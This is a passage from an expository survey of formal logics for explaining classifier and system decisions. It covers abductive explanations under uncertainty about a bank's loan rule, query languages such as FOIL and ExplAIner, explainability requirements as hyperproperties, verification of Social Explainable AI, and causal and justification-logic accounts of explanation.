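Here λ is a list of feature values, and AXp(λ, c) means that λ is an abductive explanation of decision c. Every subjective explanation is also objective, because the real classifier is always among those the agent can't rule out, but the reverse is often false. With finitely many features, every decision has an objective abductive explanation, but the agent may not know any of them.

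One example is a conference that accepts or rejects papers according to significance, originality, clarity and anonymity. An author knows that the system accepts papers with all four qualities, that adding a quality never turns an acceptance into a rejection, and that the system rejects every paper that isn't anonymous. This knowledge rules out all but 19 of the 65,536 possible classifiers. The author's paper has every quality except clarity, and the system accepts it. One of the 19 classifiers requires anonymity and either originality or clarity, so "original and anonymous" explains the acceptance. Another requires significance and anonymity, so the explanation is "significant and anonymous". No list of qualities is an abductive explanation under both classifiers.

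### Knowing that there is a reason and knowing which

The loan example shows how such knowledge can grow with each query. An applicant with input 1111 who knows nothing about the bank's rule starts with all 65,536 classifiers. Suppose they find out what the bank does with all four inputs that have proof of income and savings, 1100, 1101, 1110 and 1111, and it accepts each of them. That leaves 2^12, or 4,096, classifiers. Proof of income and savings guarantee acceptance in all of them, but one or both may be unnecessary:

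| What it takes to guarantee acceptance, considering only x1 and x2 | Classifiers |
|---|---|
| both x1 and x2 | 3,600 |
| x1 alone, but not x2 alone | 240 |
| x2 alone, but not x1 alone | 240 |
| either one alone | 15 |
| neither, since the bank accepts everybody | 1 |

The applicant therefore knows that some part of {x1, x2} is an abductive explanation, but doesn't know which part. The logic expresses this difference through the position of □F, the operator for "knows". The formula □F (AXp(⊤) ∨ AXp(x1) ∨ AXp(x2) ∨ AXp(x1 ∧ x2)) is true, where ⊤ is the empty list and the decision "accept" is omitted for brevity. But □F AXp(λ) is false for each of the four lists λ.

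If the bank refuses 1000, proof of income isn't enough by itself, and if it refuses 0100, savings aren't either. Together, these refusals leave 1,024 possible classifiers, and {x1, x2} is an abductive explanation for 1111 in all of them. The applicant then knows a correct reason for the decision while knowing only six of the bank's 16 decisions.

The applicant still doesn't know all the reasons. They can't yet tell whether a guarantor could replace the savings, because that depends on how the classifier decides 1010 and 1011. But they can infer from the duality between abductive and contrastive explanations that every contrastive explanation includes proof of income or savings.

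General knowledge about the rule can replace some queries. If the applicant knows that an extra asset never hurts, only 168 classifiers remain possible. Acceptance of 1100 then implies acceptance of the other three inputs with income and savings, so three queries (1100, 1000 and 0100) are enough instead of six, and they leave 50 classifiers. Without such knowledge, the number of queries grows exponentially with the number of features the reason leaves open, as in any exact check of a black box.

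The logic doesn't count classifiers or assign them probabilities. It treats the applicant's 4,096 possibilities the same whether {x1, x2} is the explanation in 3,600 of them or in one. This is sensible because the 65,536 classifiers aren't equally likely, since banks rarely use a rule that accepts applicants at random.

*Logics for Binary-input Classifiers and Their Explanations* (Liu and Lorini, 2022) formulates the problem of automatically checking whether there is a list of feature values that is an abductive explanation under every classifier consistent with what an agent knows. No such list exists after the four acceptances, but one does after the two refusals.

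However, the applicant might not care about proving that neither income nor savings is superfluous, since after the four acceptances they already know that the two together are enough. One could require less and look for a smallest list that the agent knows to be sufficient, which here is {x1, x2}. Such a list exists as soon as the agent knows the decision on their own input, since all their features together guarantee that decision. This notion seems more useful for someone who wants to be sure of getting a loan, though someone who wants to know which of their assets mattered needs the stricter one.

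### Learning about the classifier

Another operator describes what happens when the agent gets new information. The formula [φ!]ψ means that ψ holds after the agent discards every classifier for which φ fails at some input. The operator resembles the one in public announcement logic, except that it removes whole classifiers rather than worlds and keeps all the inputs.

A query is one kind of update. Updating with (x1 ∧ ¬x2 ∧ ¬x3 ∧ ¬x4) → t(refuse) records that the bank refuses 1000. An update can also add more general information. For example, the conference author may learn that the system accepts all papers that are original and anonymous. This reduces the 19 classifiers to six, and the author then knows that all or part of "original and anonymous" explains the acceptance. The explanation is the whole phrase in five of the six classifiers and "anonymous" alone in the sixth.

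Lorini gives an example in which learning that a classifier is biased lets someone explain its decision. Bob has a good salary but no permanent job and no EU citizenship, and a bank has refused him a loan. He knows that the bank accepts everyone with a permanent job and refuses everyone with neither a permanent job nor a good salary. Two classifiers fit what he knows. One accepts only people with a permanent job, and the other also accepts EU citizens with a good salary. Bob then learns that the bank's classifier is biased with respect to citizenship. This rules out the first classifier, so he now knows that he was refused because he has neither a permanent job nor EU citizenship.

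The same operator suggests a better use for surrogates. Suppose the bank tells applicants, truthfully, that "accept if x1" is right about all but one of the 16 inputs. Sixteen classifiers fit this statement, one for each input where the error could be. Applicant 1000 has proof of income but was refused, so the error must be in their own case, which leaves only the target classifier. This applicant can work out the bank's whole rule, including what they need to change, from the surrogate, its fidelity and a single decision.

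Applicant 1111 learns less. Their acceptance leaves 15 possible classifiers, and proof of income guarantees acceptance in only eight of them. But this applicant knows that the rule may be wrong about someone with proof of income. Ex-PCTL can't represent either inference.

All this depends on the information being true. If the bank presents "accept if x1" as its actual rule, the real classifier doesn't satisfy the statement, so [φ!]ψ is trivially true for every ψ, even a contradictory one. The logic can therefore describe what people learn from an honest report about a surrogate, but not what they come to believe when someone passes the surrogate off as the target.

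Satisfiability in the black-box logic also takes polynomial time for a fixed finite set of features, but the hidden constant is vastly larger because the algorithm has to try sets of classifiers instead of single ones. With four features, there are about 2^65,536 such sets. For infinitely many features, the problem is in NEXPTIME. Lorini's slides list its exact complexity and the complexity of the update operator as open problems.

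### Precedents as a partly known classifier

With courts, too, people know the decision rule only from past decisions. In *Bridging Case-based Reasoning in Law and Reasoning about Classifiers* (2022), Liu, Lorini and colleagues apply BCL to precedents. The features are legal factors, each favouring either the plaintiff or the defendant. The possible outcomes are a win for the plaintiff, a win for the defendant, and "?" if the precedents do not settle the case.

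A precedent also decides every case at least as strong for the winning side. In their example about trade secrets, the plaintiff won because the defendant had obtained the secret by deception, even though the information was available elsewhere and the plaintiff had disclosed it to outsiders. A later plaintiff who was deceived and never disclosed the secret must therefore win too, unless a new factor favours the defendant. The example has six factors, which give 64 possible situations. This precedent decides 16 of them, and a second one, which the defendant won because of voluntary disclosure, decides another eight. The other 40 remain open.

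Liu and colleagues prove that a set of precedents is consistent exactly when its translation into BCL is satisfiable in a suitable class of models. They also connect the judge's stated reason to abductive explanations. Deception alone doesn't guarantee that the plaintiff wins, because a later case might include a new factor for the defendant, such as a product that is easy to reverse-engineer. Deception together with the absence of that factor does guarantee it. The judge's reason is the part of this combination that lists the factors present, which here is deception.

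### Query languages in first-order logic

BCL has no variables for explanations, so stating that some abductive explanation leaves out savings requires a separate clause for every candidate. Four features allow 81 lists of values, and 20 allow about 3.5 billion.

First-order logic can say "there is an explanation such that" directly. Arenas, Baez and colleagues (2021), in *Foundations of Symbolic Languages for Model Interpretability*, use this in FOIL, a query language for classifiers. Its variables stand for partial inputs, in which some features have no value. For example, 11⊥⊥ has values only for income and savings. There are just two basic predicates. Pos(x) means that x is a complete input that the model accepts, and x ⊆ y means that one can get y from x by filling in missing values (or none). This formula states that y guarantees the decision on x:

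Full(x) ∧ y ⊆ x ∧ ∀z ((y ⊆ z ∧ Full(z)) → (Pos(x) ↔ Pos(z)))

Full(x) means that x has no missing values. One can define it from ⊆ with the same formula for any number of features.

FOIL queries can be hard to answer even for decision trees. One NP-hard query is whether a partial input can be completed so that it is accepted and stays accepted after any single change. In the loan example the answer is always no, because the target rejects anyone who loses proof of income. But many queries can be answered quickly in practice. Arenas, Baez and colleagues tested 60 random queries on decision trees with up to 350 features and 1,000 leaves, and none took more than 2.5 seconds on a slow personal computer.

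Later work found more serious limits. *ExplAIner* (Arenas, Barceló and colleagues, 2026) proves that no FOIL formula can pick out the smallest abductive explanation, even for decision trees. FOIL can state that no feature of an explanation is superfluous, which is true of both {x1} and {x2, x3, x4} for applicant 0000, but it cannot compare their sizes.

The proof uses a model that accepts an input if all the features in a first block are 1 or all the features in a second block are 1. For the input with only ones, each block is an abductive explanation. The second block is a smallest one if the blocks are equally long, but not if it has one more feature than the first. A formula with a fixed depth of nested quantifiers can't distinguish sufficiently long blocks whose lengths differ by one from blocks of equal length, so it has the same truth value in both cases.

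They also prove that FOIL queries can be arbitrarily hard within the polynomial hierarchy, a series of complexity classes that starts with NP and Σ₂ᴾ, so a solver can't answer all of them with a reasonable number of calls. Their new language, ExplAIner, adds a predicate that compares how many features have values, and restricts how quantifiers can be combined. It can express smallest explanations, and each query needs only a fixed number of solver calls. A companion language, Opt-FOIL, uses a polynomial number of calls to find an explanation instead of just checking one.

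*A Uniform Language to Explain Decision Trees* (2023) presents an earlier successor to FOIL for decision trees, whereas ExplAIner covers any class of models for which one can check in polynomial time whether a partial input guarantees a decision. Such classes include decision trees and some kinds of circuit. This check is NP-hard for neural networks, so the new bounds don't apply to them.

### Two classifiers and several users

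A BCL model has only one decision function, so comparing a surrogate with its target normally takes two models. But because BCL allows any finite number of decisions, there is a way around this. One can let the function return a pair, with the target's decision first and the surrogate's second. A single formula then states that the two agree on everyone with proof of income and savings:

[∅] ((x1 ∧ x2) → (t(accept, accept) ∨ t(refuse, refuse)))

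Carrying a reason over from a surrogate to its target requires a premise of this kind. The device also works in the black-box logic, where a user who has read the surrogate would be uncertain only about the first decision in each pair.

Arenas, Baez and colleagues suggest extending FOIL with a separate Pos predicate for each model, so that one could ask whether two models are equivalent or differ on inputs of a certain kind. They warn that this may affect the complexity in ways that are hard to predict. They also note that FOIL would need a way to count inputs to express SHAP scores. Output fidelity is also a count, so FOIL can't express it in general either. BCL can express a fidelity of 15/16 only by listing every classifier that has it.

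The black-box logic has a single agent, so it can describe an applicant who doesn't know the bank's rule, but not a clerk who knows the rule and has to explain it to that applicant. In their 2022 paper, Liu and Lorini left a version with several agents to future work. Each agent would have their own uncertainty about the classifier, and they would explain by exchanging information. Lorini's slides from November 2022 still list this as a planned extension.

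The slides also sketch a way to rank the possible classifiers from worse to better. A formula can then state that a classifier ought to be free of bias, whether or not the actual classifier is.

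## Explainability as a requirement on a running system

Besides avoiding bias, a bank may have to make sure that every applicant it refuses can find out why. A good explanation to one applicant isn't enough, because the requirement applies to the whole decision system and everyone it affects.

*An Information-Flow Perspective on Explainability Requirements* (Finkbeiner, Frenkel and Siber, 2025) treats explainability requirements as rules about the flow of information. A rule specifies what the system must explain, in what terms, when and to whom. An algorithm then checks whether a model of the system always provides enough information to satisfy the rule. Security researchers have long used similar rules to specify what a system must keep secret, so one logic can express both kinds of requirement and can be used to find conflicts between them.

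### Time, knowledge and "what if"

The model is a finite set of states with transitions between them. A run is an infinite path through the states, with a record of which facts hold at each step. Each agent observes some of these facts and controls some of them. The facts an agent controls are its actions.

Finkbeiner and Siber (2025), in *Explainability Requirements as Hyperproperties*, combine three kinds of operator in a logic they call YLTL (the Y is for "why"):

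- □φ means that φ holds at every step from now on. The box is about time here, not necessity.
- K_a φ still means that agent a knows φ, but the worlds are now runs: φ must hold at the present step of every run that has looked the same to a so far. The agent remembers everything it has observed and can count steps.
- φ ◇→ ψ means that if φ had been true, ψ might have been true. It is true if ψ holds in one of the closest runs where φ holds. One run is closer to the actual run than another if it makes only some of the other's changes.

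One example is a hiring system with two agents, Recruiter and Applicant. In each round, Recruiter picks a preferred job (accounting, sales or IT) and a preferred gender, while Applicant picks a job and a gender to apply with. Applicant gets an offer if the job and gender both match. In the explainable version, Applicant sees Recruiter's preference once both agents have chosen, while in the other version it stays hidden.

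The main requirement is internal counterfactual explainability:

□(¬offer → ⋁ K_a((α ∧ β) ◇→ offer))

The sign ⋁ means "for at least one pair", and α and β are attributes of Applicant. Whenever there is no offer, there must be a pair of attributes that Applicant knows might have brought one. (As printed, the formula fails in both versions at the first step, when nobody has applied yet. It should apply only to later steps.)

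Suppose a woman applies for IT when Recruiter wants a woman for sales. She would have got the offer by applying for sales. In the hidden version she can't know this because, for all she knows, Recruiter wanted a woman for accounting. The same problem arises for every other pair of attributes, so the requirement fails. In the explainable version she sees the preference and knows which job would have got her the offer.

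### Weaker requirements

Finkbeiner and Siber define three variants:

| Requirement | What must be true whenever there is no offer |
|---|---|
| Internal | Applicant knows a particular pair of their own attributes that might have brought an offer |
| Weak | Applicant knows that some pair of their own attributes might have, but perhaps not which |
| General | like internal, but the pair can include Recruiter's preferences |
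| External | Recruiter knows a particular pair of Applicant's attributes that might have brought an offer |

The internal requirement entails the weak and the general ones, but neither entails it. The version of the hiring system with hidden preferences satisfies the weak and general requirements but not the internal one. It satisfies the general one because Applicant knows that Recruiter might have made an offer if Recruiter had preferred exactly the job and gender in the application. If Applicant can't qualify for accounting, the version with visible preferences satisfies the general requirement but not the internal one, because sometimes only a different preference would have helped.

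However, the printed formula for the weak requirement doesn't have this meaning. It puts the choice of attributes inside the if-clause: K_a((⋁ (α ∧ β)) ◇→ offer). This means "if Applicant had had some pair of attributes, there might have been an offer". But Applicant always has some pair of attributes, so the closest run is the actual one. That run has no offer, so the formula is false. The formula K_a(⋁ ((α ∧ β) ◇→ offer)) expresses the intended meaning, and the internal requirement entails it.

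Each agent has its own measure of closeness between runs. Finkbeiner and Siber suggest leaving runs with a different gender out of Applicant's comparison, because "you would have got the offer as a man" is not advice anyone can act on. The version with visible preferences then fails the internal requirement, since changing jobs doesn't help someone of the wrong gender. It still satisfies the external requirement because Recruiter still considers those runs. Leaving them out of Applicant's comparison suits an applicant who wants to do better next time, but not one who needs that comparison to prove discrimination.

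### Causes instead of lists

Listing pairs of attributes works for a decision made in one round. But in an auction, a bidder may have lost because of something they did or didn't do at any of several earlier steps, and no finite list covers every case. Finkbeiner and colleagues therefore extend the logic with a quantifier over causes. The formula X ⇝_A ψ means that X is the cause of ψ when only the actions in A can vary.

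To find this cause, one holds all other actions fixed and considers every alternative sequence of the actions in A. A sequence belongs to the cause if ψ still occurs under it, and also under every sequence that makes only part of its changes. They then define three requirements for an agent a and an effect ψ:

| Requirement | Formula | Actions that can vary |
|---|---|---|
| Internal (ICE) | □(ψ → ∃X K_a(X ⇝_A ψ)) | those of a |
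| External (ECE) | the same | those of everyone else |
| Full (FCE) | the same | everyone's |

Because ∃X comes before K_a, the same X must be the cause in every run that the agent can't rule out. FCE entails both ICE and ECE, but neither ICE nor ECE entails the other.

In a deterministic system, someone who knows the cause of an effect that has occurred also knows that the effect has occurred. If chance plays a part, they may know only that the effect could have occurred.

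### The applicant with input 1000

Suppose applicant 1000 sees only their own four features and the bank's refusal. The features count as the applicant's actions, and ψ is "refused". If the bank uses the target's rule in every run of the model, the applicant automatically knows the rule, and ICE holds without any explanation.

As in the black-box logic, the model therefore has to allow more than one rule. Suppose the bank secretly uses either the target's rule or a stricter one, "accept if x1 and x2". Both refuse 1000, but for different reasons:

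| Rule | Cause of the refusal |
|---|---|
| x1 ∧ (x2 ∨ x3 ∨ x4) | no savings, no guarantor and no long employment |
| x1 ∧ x2 | no savings |

The two runs look the same to the applicant but have different causes, so ICE fails. If the bank's choice of rule counts as its action, ECE holds for this applicant. The bank would have refused under either rule, and the applicant knows that the choice made no difference.

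To satisfy ICE, the bank has to send a signal that depends on the rule. Sending everyone the surrogate "accept if x1" under both rules doesn't satisfy it. A green light for one rule and a red light for the other would be enough. Two false sentences would also be enough if the bank always sent one under the first rule and the other under the second, because an agent who knows all the possible runs could work out the rule from the sentence. ICE therefore tests whether the applicant receives enough information, but not whether the message is true or whether a person could understand it.

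### Why one run is not enough

A hyperproperty is a property of a set of runs. An ordinary requirement, such as "the bank never accepts anyone without proof of income", is a property of single runs, since one can check each run separately. Whether a run satisfies ICE, however, depends on which other runs are possible. If the bank always uses the target's rule, the run in which it refuses 1000 satisfies ICE. If the bank could also use the stricter rule, the same run violates ICE.

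Both knowledge and counterfactuals require comparisons between runs. Whether an applicant knows something depends on all the runs that would have looked the same to them, and whether a feature made a difference depends on runs where that feature is different. Evaluating "the applicant knows why" therefore requires the actual run, the runs that look like it to the applicant, and altered versions of each. An auditor cannot do this from a complete log of the bank's actions alone, and also needs to know how the bank could have acted in other runs.

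### One person's explanation, another person's secret

Finkbeiner and colleagues use another hiring case to introduce the conflict between explainability and privacy. A firm rejects an applicant for asking for too much pay. If the applicant sees the firm accept a similar application, they can infer something about the other person's future salary.

To see how this works, suppose a firm hires anyone who passes a confidential assessment and asks for no more than a secret limit, which is either £50,000 or £70,000. Cara asks for £60,000 and is unsuccessful. She sees that the firm has hired Dan, who must have asked for either £40,000 or £60,000. Three situations are possible:

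| Limit | Cara's assessment | Would asking for £40,000 have helped Cara? | What Dan may have asked for |
|---|---|---|---|
| £50,000 | passed | yes | £40,000 |
| £50,000 | failed | no | £40,000 |
| £70,000 | failed | no | £40,000 or £60,000 |

Suppose the first row is the actual situation. Without an explanation, Cara can't rule out the third row, so she doesn't know what Dan asked for. But ICE requires her to know that a lower request would have helped, which is true only in the first row. Any explanation that satisfies ICE therefore reveals to her that Dan asked for £40,000, however it is worded. The firm has to hide Dan's result from Cara or give up one of the two requirements.

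In other systems, a well-chosen signal satisfies both. Finkbeiner and colleagues' main example is a Dutch auction, in which the price falls at every step and the first bidder wins, with ties decided by chance. Suppose Bidder 2 bids at the second step and Bidder 1 at the third. Bidder 1 would have won by bidding at the first step, and might have won a tie at the second. In a blind auction, Bidder 1 can't know this, because as far as Bidder 1 can tell, Bidder 2 may have bid at the first step, which would have made a bid at the second too late.

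Making all bids public solves this problem but exposes everyone's bids. In a third version, the system signals to everyone when the first bid arrives, without naming the bidder. With three or more bidders, the results are:

| Auction | ICE | ECE | FCE | Privacy of Bidder 2's bids |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | no | no | no | yes |
| Public | yes | yes | yes | no |
| With signal | yes | no | no | yes |

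With only two bidders, the signal violates privacy too, because a bidder who hasn't bid knows that it must have been the other one.

The privacy requirement, □¬K_1(b2), requires that Bidder 1 never know that Bidder 2 is bidding (b2). This is weaker than Finkbeiner and colleagues' description of it, in which Bidder 1 never knows *whether* Bidder 2 is bidding. While the auction is open and there has been no signal, Bidder 1 knows that Bidder 2 isn't bidding, so adding ¬K_1(¬b2) to the requirement would make the version with the signal fail.

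ICE is also less helpful when Bidder 1 loses a tie. The same actions could have led to a win, so the cause of the loss is the empty set, and Bidder 1 counts as knowing the cause. Finkbeiner and colleagues interpret this as knowing that one's actions were already optimal. But if the tie happened at the second step, Bidder 1 would have been certain to win by bidding at the first.

### Checking the requirements automatically

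A search through all possible causes looks hopeless, because each is a set of action sequences and there may be infinitely many such sets. Model checking is undecidable for logics with unrestricted quantifiers of this kind. Here, however, the cause in a given run at a given step is always uniquely determined, so the algorithm only has to test whether the causes in different runs are equal:

1. It represents each run it needs to compare by a separate copy of the system's variables, which must follow the system's transitions.
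2. It replaces "a knows φ" by "φ holds in every run that has looked the same to a so far".
3. It replaces "there is a cause X" by a test on every possible sequence of actions. Each sequence must belong to the cause in all of the runs being compared or in none of them.

For applicant 1000, the alternative input 1010 fails this test. It belongs to the cause under the stricter rule, where it still leads to a refusal, but not under the target's rule, where it leads to acceptance.

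In general, the memory that the algorithm needs can grow as a tower of exponentials whose height depends on how deeply the knowledge and cause operators are nested. Logics of knowledge and time have a similar lower bound even without causes. ICE, ECE and FCE need much less memory, which grows exponentially with the size of the effect's formula and polynomially with the size of the system, though the system can grow exponentially with the number of agents.

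YLTL is also decidable. Finkbeiner and Siber translate it into a first-order logic that can compare the same step in several runs and already has a model-checking algorithm. They leave practical tools for YLTL to future work.

Finkbeiner and colleagues tested a prototype for their extended logic on small games. With five bidders, each explainability check on the auction took 7 to 11 seconds, and each privacy check took under 1.3 seconds.

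Another example is rock paper scissors with a fourth option, the well, which beats rock and scissors but loses to paper. A player who loses with rock can't tell whether the opponent chose paper or the well, so they don't know which move would have won. This game satisfies ECE but not ICE, while the auction with the signal satisfies ICE but not ECE.

The largest test was a cooperative coin game for up to 12 players, with 4,096 transitions. All the players win if their coins match, and each sees only their own coin and the result. With more than two players, ICE holds only if the system tells a player when theirs was the only coin that didn't match. But that player then also knows what everyone else chose, so the version that satisfies ICE violates privacy.

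These results show that the requirements distinguish between systems in sensible ways, at least on small models. They don't show that anyone could check a large neural network this way. As with ATCTL, someone would first have to build and justify a finite model of the network.

### Sufficient reasons in a running system

One can also explain a single run without considering what anyone knows. *Sufficient Reasons and Explanations for Reactive Systems* (Frenkel and Rutman Moshe, 2026) extends abductive explanations from classifiers to systems that keep receiving inputs. In such a system, a sufficient reason is a set of inputs at particular steps that guarantees the effect. Checking whether a set of inputs is a sufficient reason is PSPACE-complete, as is model checking for this kind of temporal logic.

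One example is a system that grants two users access to a resource but never serves user 2 again once user 1 has made a request. If both users make requests at every step, user 1's first request is enough to guarantee that user 2 never gets access.

Some effects have no minimal reason of this kind. For example, any infinite set of user 1's requests is enough to ensure that user 1 gets access infinitely often, and removing a request from the set still leaves an infinite set. Frenkel and Rutman Moshe therefore also allow general reasons, such as "user 1 makes infinitely many requests", and prove that there is always exactly one weakest general reason.

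But this weakest reason is the set of all input sequences that lead to the effect, so it is the same for every run where the effect occurs. At the bank, applicants 0000 and 1000 would both be told that the rule doesn't accept their input. This reason describes the rule completely, but it doesn't show either applicant which part of the rule matters in their case.

### Strategic ability in Social Explainable AI

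*Towards Modelling and Verification of Social Explainable AI* (Kurpiewski, Jamroga and Sidoruk, 2023) applies ATL*, a logic of strategies, to Social Explainable AI. In this proposed design, each person has a personal AI assistant, and the assistants learn by exchanging models. The ATL* formula ⟨⟨A⟩⟩γ means that the agents in group A have a strategy that makes γ true whatever the other agents do.

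Being able to bring about an outcome is different from being able to find out why it happened. Applicant has no strategy that guarantees an eventual offer in either version of the hiring system, because Recruiter chooses at the same time. But the versions differ in what Applicant learns after a rejection.

Kurpiewski and colleagues model how each assistant gathers data, trains a model and passes it to the next assistant in a ring. They add an attacker who either intercepts the models or impersonates an assistant and lies about the quality of its model. They then check two properties:

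- The attacker can keep the quality of every honest assistant's model at or below a given level. This was false in every case.
- The attacker can do this to at least one assistant. This was true in every case.

The largest models checked had five agents. The five-agent model with the impersonator had about 624 million transitions, and each property took more than seven hours to check. With six agents, the tool reached its eight-hour limit. Strategic ability is hard to check when agents see only part of the system. According to *STV+Reductions* (2023), the problem ranges from EXPTIME-complete to undecidable for agents who remember everything. Kurpiewski and colleagues reduce the difficulty by using approximations and considering only strategies without memory.

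Jamroga, Kim and Kurpiewski (2024), in *Scalable Verification of Social Explainable AI by Variable Abstraction*, replaced the logic of strategies with a simpler temporal logic. They studied 27 families of models, one for each combination of three kinds of network, three ways of merging models and three threat scenarios, including one without an attacker. They checked three properties: that the system never gets stuck, that average model quality eventually rises above zero, and that it does so if every honest assistant trains properly. The second property failed in every case, probably because assistants are allowed to skip training.

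Removing some variables from the models reduced the number of states for one family of networks with four agents from about 25 million to 1,995. Checks that had run out of memory above four agents now worked for up to nine.

The results of both projects concern the robustness of a learning network that is meant to be explainable, and neither project checked the content of any explanation. The models record how much data an assistant has, how its training went and how good its model is. They have no variable for what the assistant tells its user, so a network could pass every check even if its assistants never explained anything.

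### Presentation, relevance and surrogates

Finkbeiner and Siber leave aside how to present an explanation and which explanations matter to a particular person. Whoever writes the requirement decides which effects need explaining and which actions can vary. For example, if applicant 1000 cannot change whether they have long employment, the writer can hold it fixed, and the cause of the refusal under the target's rule becomes "no savings and no guarantor". The logic does not determine whether holding it fixed is better.

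Brännström, Xanthopoulou and Jiang (2026), in *Transparency as Answerability*, start from the questions that people in different roles need answered. A rejected candidate may ask why they were rejected, while an auditor may ask whether all candidates get equal treatment. A system is transparent to a role if its structure contains the information that settles that role's questions and the role has access to that information. They apply this definition to an AI recruitment tool that a municipality was considering, where the supplier holds some of the information and the municipality holds some. This gives a more principled way to decide what a system must explain, but it too leaves aside whether people would understand the answers.

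None of these logics has an operator for how well a surrogate matches its target, though the surrogate's text can be included among the system's outputs, like the message "accept if x1". A bank could satisfy ICE while sending applicants a badly inaccurate surrogate, as long as some other output carried the necessary information. The agents in the model would not be misled, because they know every possible run of the system and draw every conclusion that follows from what they observe, which real applicants cannot do.

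## Explanations fitted to what a person already believes

Suppose applicant 1000 has read the surrogate "accept if x1" and believes that proof of income is enough, but the bank refuses the loan. This applicant holds a false belief, unlike an applicant who never saw the surrogate or a clerk who knows the target's rule. In three formal accounts, one each from the theory of causation, justification logic and automated planning, what counts as an explanation for a person depends on what they know or believe. The three accounts treat this applicant quite differently.

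### A fact that would be a cause if it were true

Halpern and Pearl (2008), in *Causes and Explanations*, define an explanation as a fact that someone is not certain of but that, if true, would be a cause of what they want explained. In an example they borrow from the philosopher Peter Gärdenfors, someone asks why Mr Johansson has lung cancer. If the person asking doesn't know that he worked in asbestos manufacturing, that fact can explain the illness. If they already know this, they may instead need to hear how asbestos fibres and lung cancer are connected.

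The definition uses a causal model, which has an equation for each variable that gives its value in terms of the others. The context is a setting of the background factors, and K is the set of contexts that the person considers possible. A fact X = x, which can involve several variables, explains φ relative to K if:

1. φ is true in every context in K, so the person already accepts that it happened.
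2. X = x is a sufficient cause of φ in every context in K where X = x is true. Roughly, changing X would have prevented φ, perhaps with some other variables also set to suitable values.
3. No smaller part of X = x meets condition 2.
4. X = x is true in some contexts in K and false in others, so it is possible but not yet known.

In one of their examples, a forest has burned down and the person suspects two arsonists, lightning or a campfire. If one match is enough to burn the forest, "the first arsonist dropped a match" explains the fire. If it takes two matches, only naming both arsonists explains it. But if it takes two matches and the person knows that only arson could have started the fire, they can work out that both arsonists did it, so no explanation meets condition 4.

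*Causality Without Causal Models* (Halpern and Pass, 2025) gives the current form of the definition. Setting X to x must bring about φ in every context in K, but φ no longer has to be true in all of them. Wherever X = x and φ are both true, at least one part of X = x must also belong to a cause of φ.

Neither version has an explanation for an applicant who is completely sure of "accept if x1" and of their own proof of income. The only possibility they allow for is acceptance, which the refusal has just ruled out. They have to start doubting something, and the definition doesn't determine what. Suppose they now consider three possibilities:

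| Bank's rule | Bank has the proof of income on file |
|---|---|
| proof of income is enough | no |
| proof of income and another asset | yes |
| proof of income and another asset | no |

(This treats the rule as a variable. Halpern and Pass point out that uncertainty about a model can always be turned into uncertainty about a context in this way.)

Two statements now meet all the conditions: "the rule also requires another asset" and "the bank lost your document". The second is false, but it still qualifies because the definition depends only on what the person considers possible. Halpern and Pearl note that it is easy to also require that the explanation be true, and a bank clearly needs that requirement.

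The abductive explanation of the refusal, "no savings, no guarantor and no long employment", fails condition 4 because the applicant already knows these facts about themselves. They don't know the rule. Halpern and Pearl's general definition, for people who are unsure of the causal model, treats an explanation as a pair of a causal statement and a fact. But its fourth condition still requires the fact to be unknown. Taken literally, this rules out Halpern and Pearl's original example, in which someone who knows about Mr Johansson's job is told that asbestos causes cancer. It would be enough to require that the person doesn't already know the whole pair.

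Probabilities can help a person choose between explanations. Suppose that before applying, the applicant gave a 10% chance to the stricter rule and, independently, a 5% chance to a lost document. The chance of refusal was 14.5%. After the refusal, the probability of the stricter rule rises to 69% and that of the lost document to 34%. These add up to more than 100% because both could be true.

Halpern and Pearl also define explanatory power, which is a different measure from the weighted sum of the same name in Ex-PCTL. It is the probability, before the person observes φ, that the proposed fact will be a cause of φ, given that the fact is true. Both of the applicant's explanations have a power of 1, so it doesn't distinguish between them. The measure is more useful for weeding out trivial explanations. Oxygen was almost certainly present at a forest fire but has very little power to explain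 it, and a falling barometer has no power to explain rain because it doesn't cause rain. Halpern and Pearl acknowledge that they have no rule for trading off power against probability.

### Understanding as being able to justify every step

Halpern and Pearl's definition of explanation includes a listener but no speaker. *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (2025) adds a speaker and treats explanation as an interaction between the two. Luo, Studer and Dastani (2023) had already modelled such an interaction in justification logic in *Providing personalized Explanations*. Their longer version, *Tailoring Explanations Through Conversation*, revises the definition of an explanation and how the explainer learns from feedback.

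Their models have two agents, an explainer and a listener. Each has an accessibility relation between worlds, as in epistemic logic, and an evidence function, which lists the formulas that each piece of evidence justifies for that agent in each world. The formula ⟦t⟧₂F means that agent 2, the listener, uses t to justify F. The term t can be a constant (a piece of evidence that needs no further analysis), a variable (a missing justification) or a combination of terms. A term is ground if it has no variables.

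An explanation is a tree of formulas, with hypotheses as its leaves and the claim as its root. The listener builds a term for the claim from their own evidence. If d justifies the step from A to B and t justifies A, then d · t justifies B. Where the listener has no justification, they put a variable in the term. The listener understands the explanation if the term for the claim is ground (contains no variables), which happens exactly when they can justify every hypothesis and step.

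The conversation then works like this:

1. The explainer gives an explanation.
2. The listener marks each formula in it with 1 or 0. For a hypothesis, 1 means "I can justify this". For a derived formula, it means "I understand everything up to here", so a single 0 is followed by zeros all the way to the claim.
3. The explainer discards every world in which the listener would have given different marks. If a derived formula gets 0 but all its premises get 1, the explainer knows that the problem is that step.
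4. The explainer considers new explanations of the original claim and further explanations of whatever the listener couldn't justify. Any that contain a part the listener is known to be unable to justify drop out.
5. Of the rest, the explainer chooses the one with the fewest parts that the listener might not be able to justify. If there is a tie, the one with the fewest steps wins.

In Luo and colleagues' example, a chatbot tells a sick user to drink more water because being sick can lead to fluid loss. The user replies 1, 0, 0, meaning they know they are sick but don't see why that leads to fluid loss. Explaining this would take many steps, so the chatbot instead explains that being sick makes you thirsty. The user can justify every part of this explanation, and the conversation ends.

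Luo and colleagues prove that such a conversation can always end in understanding if the explainer has an explanation the listener can understand. That condition is hard to meet at the bank. Suppose the bank explains the refusal by "no savings, no guarantor, no long employment". The applicant replies 1, 1, 1, 0, since they know these facts but not why they lead to a refusal. The bank can add its rule as a further hypothesis, but in this logic hearing an explanation can justify the formulas derived in it, not its hypotheses. The rule therefore helps only if the applicant already has a justification for it, such as a published lending policy. The account fits a bank with a secret rule less well than it fits a teacher who helps a pupil connect things the pupil already knows.

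The logic also gives the applicant no false belief to retract. Whatever a ground term justifies is true, so no ground term can justify the false belief that proof of income is enough. The 2023 version uses "belief" instead of "knowledge", but everything an agent believes is still true. The closest thing to a mistaken belief in the logic is an open assumption, which has a variable in place of a justification.

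In this logic, a step only has to be a true "if ..., then ..." statement that the listener can justify. It doesn't have to be causal, so a falling barometer could explain rain.

### Two sets of beliefs and the smallest change

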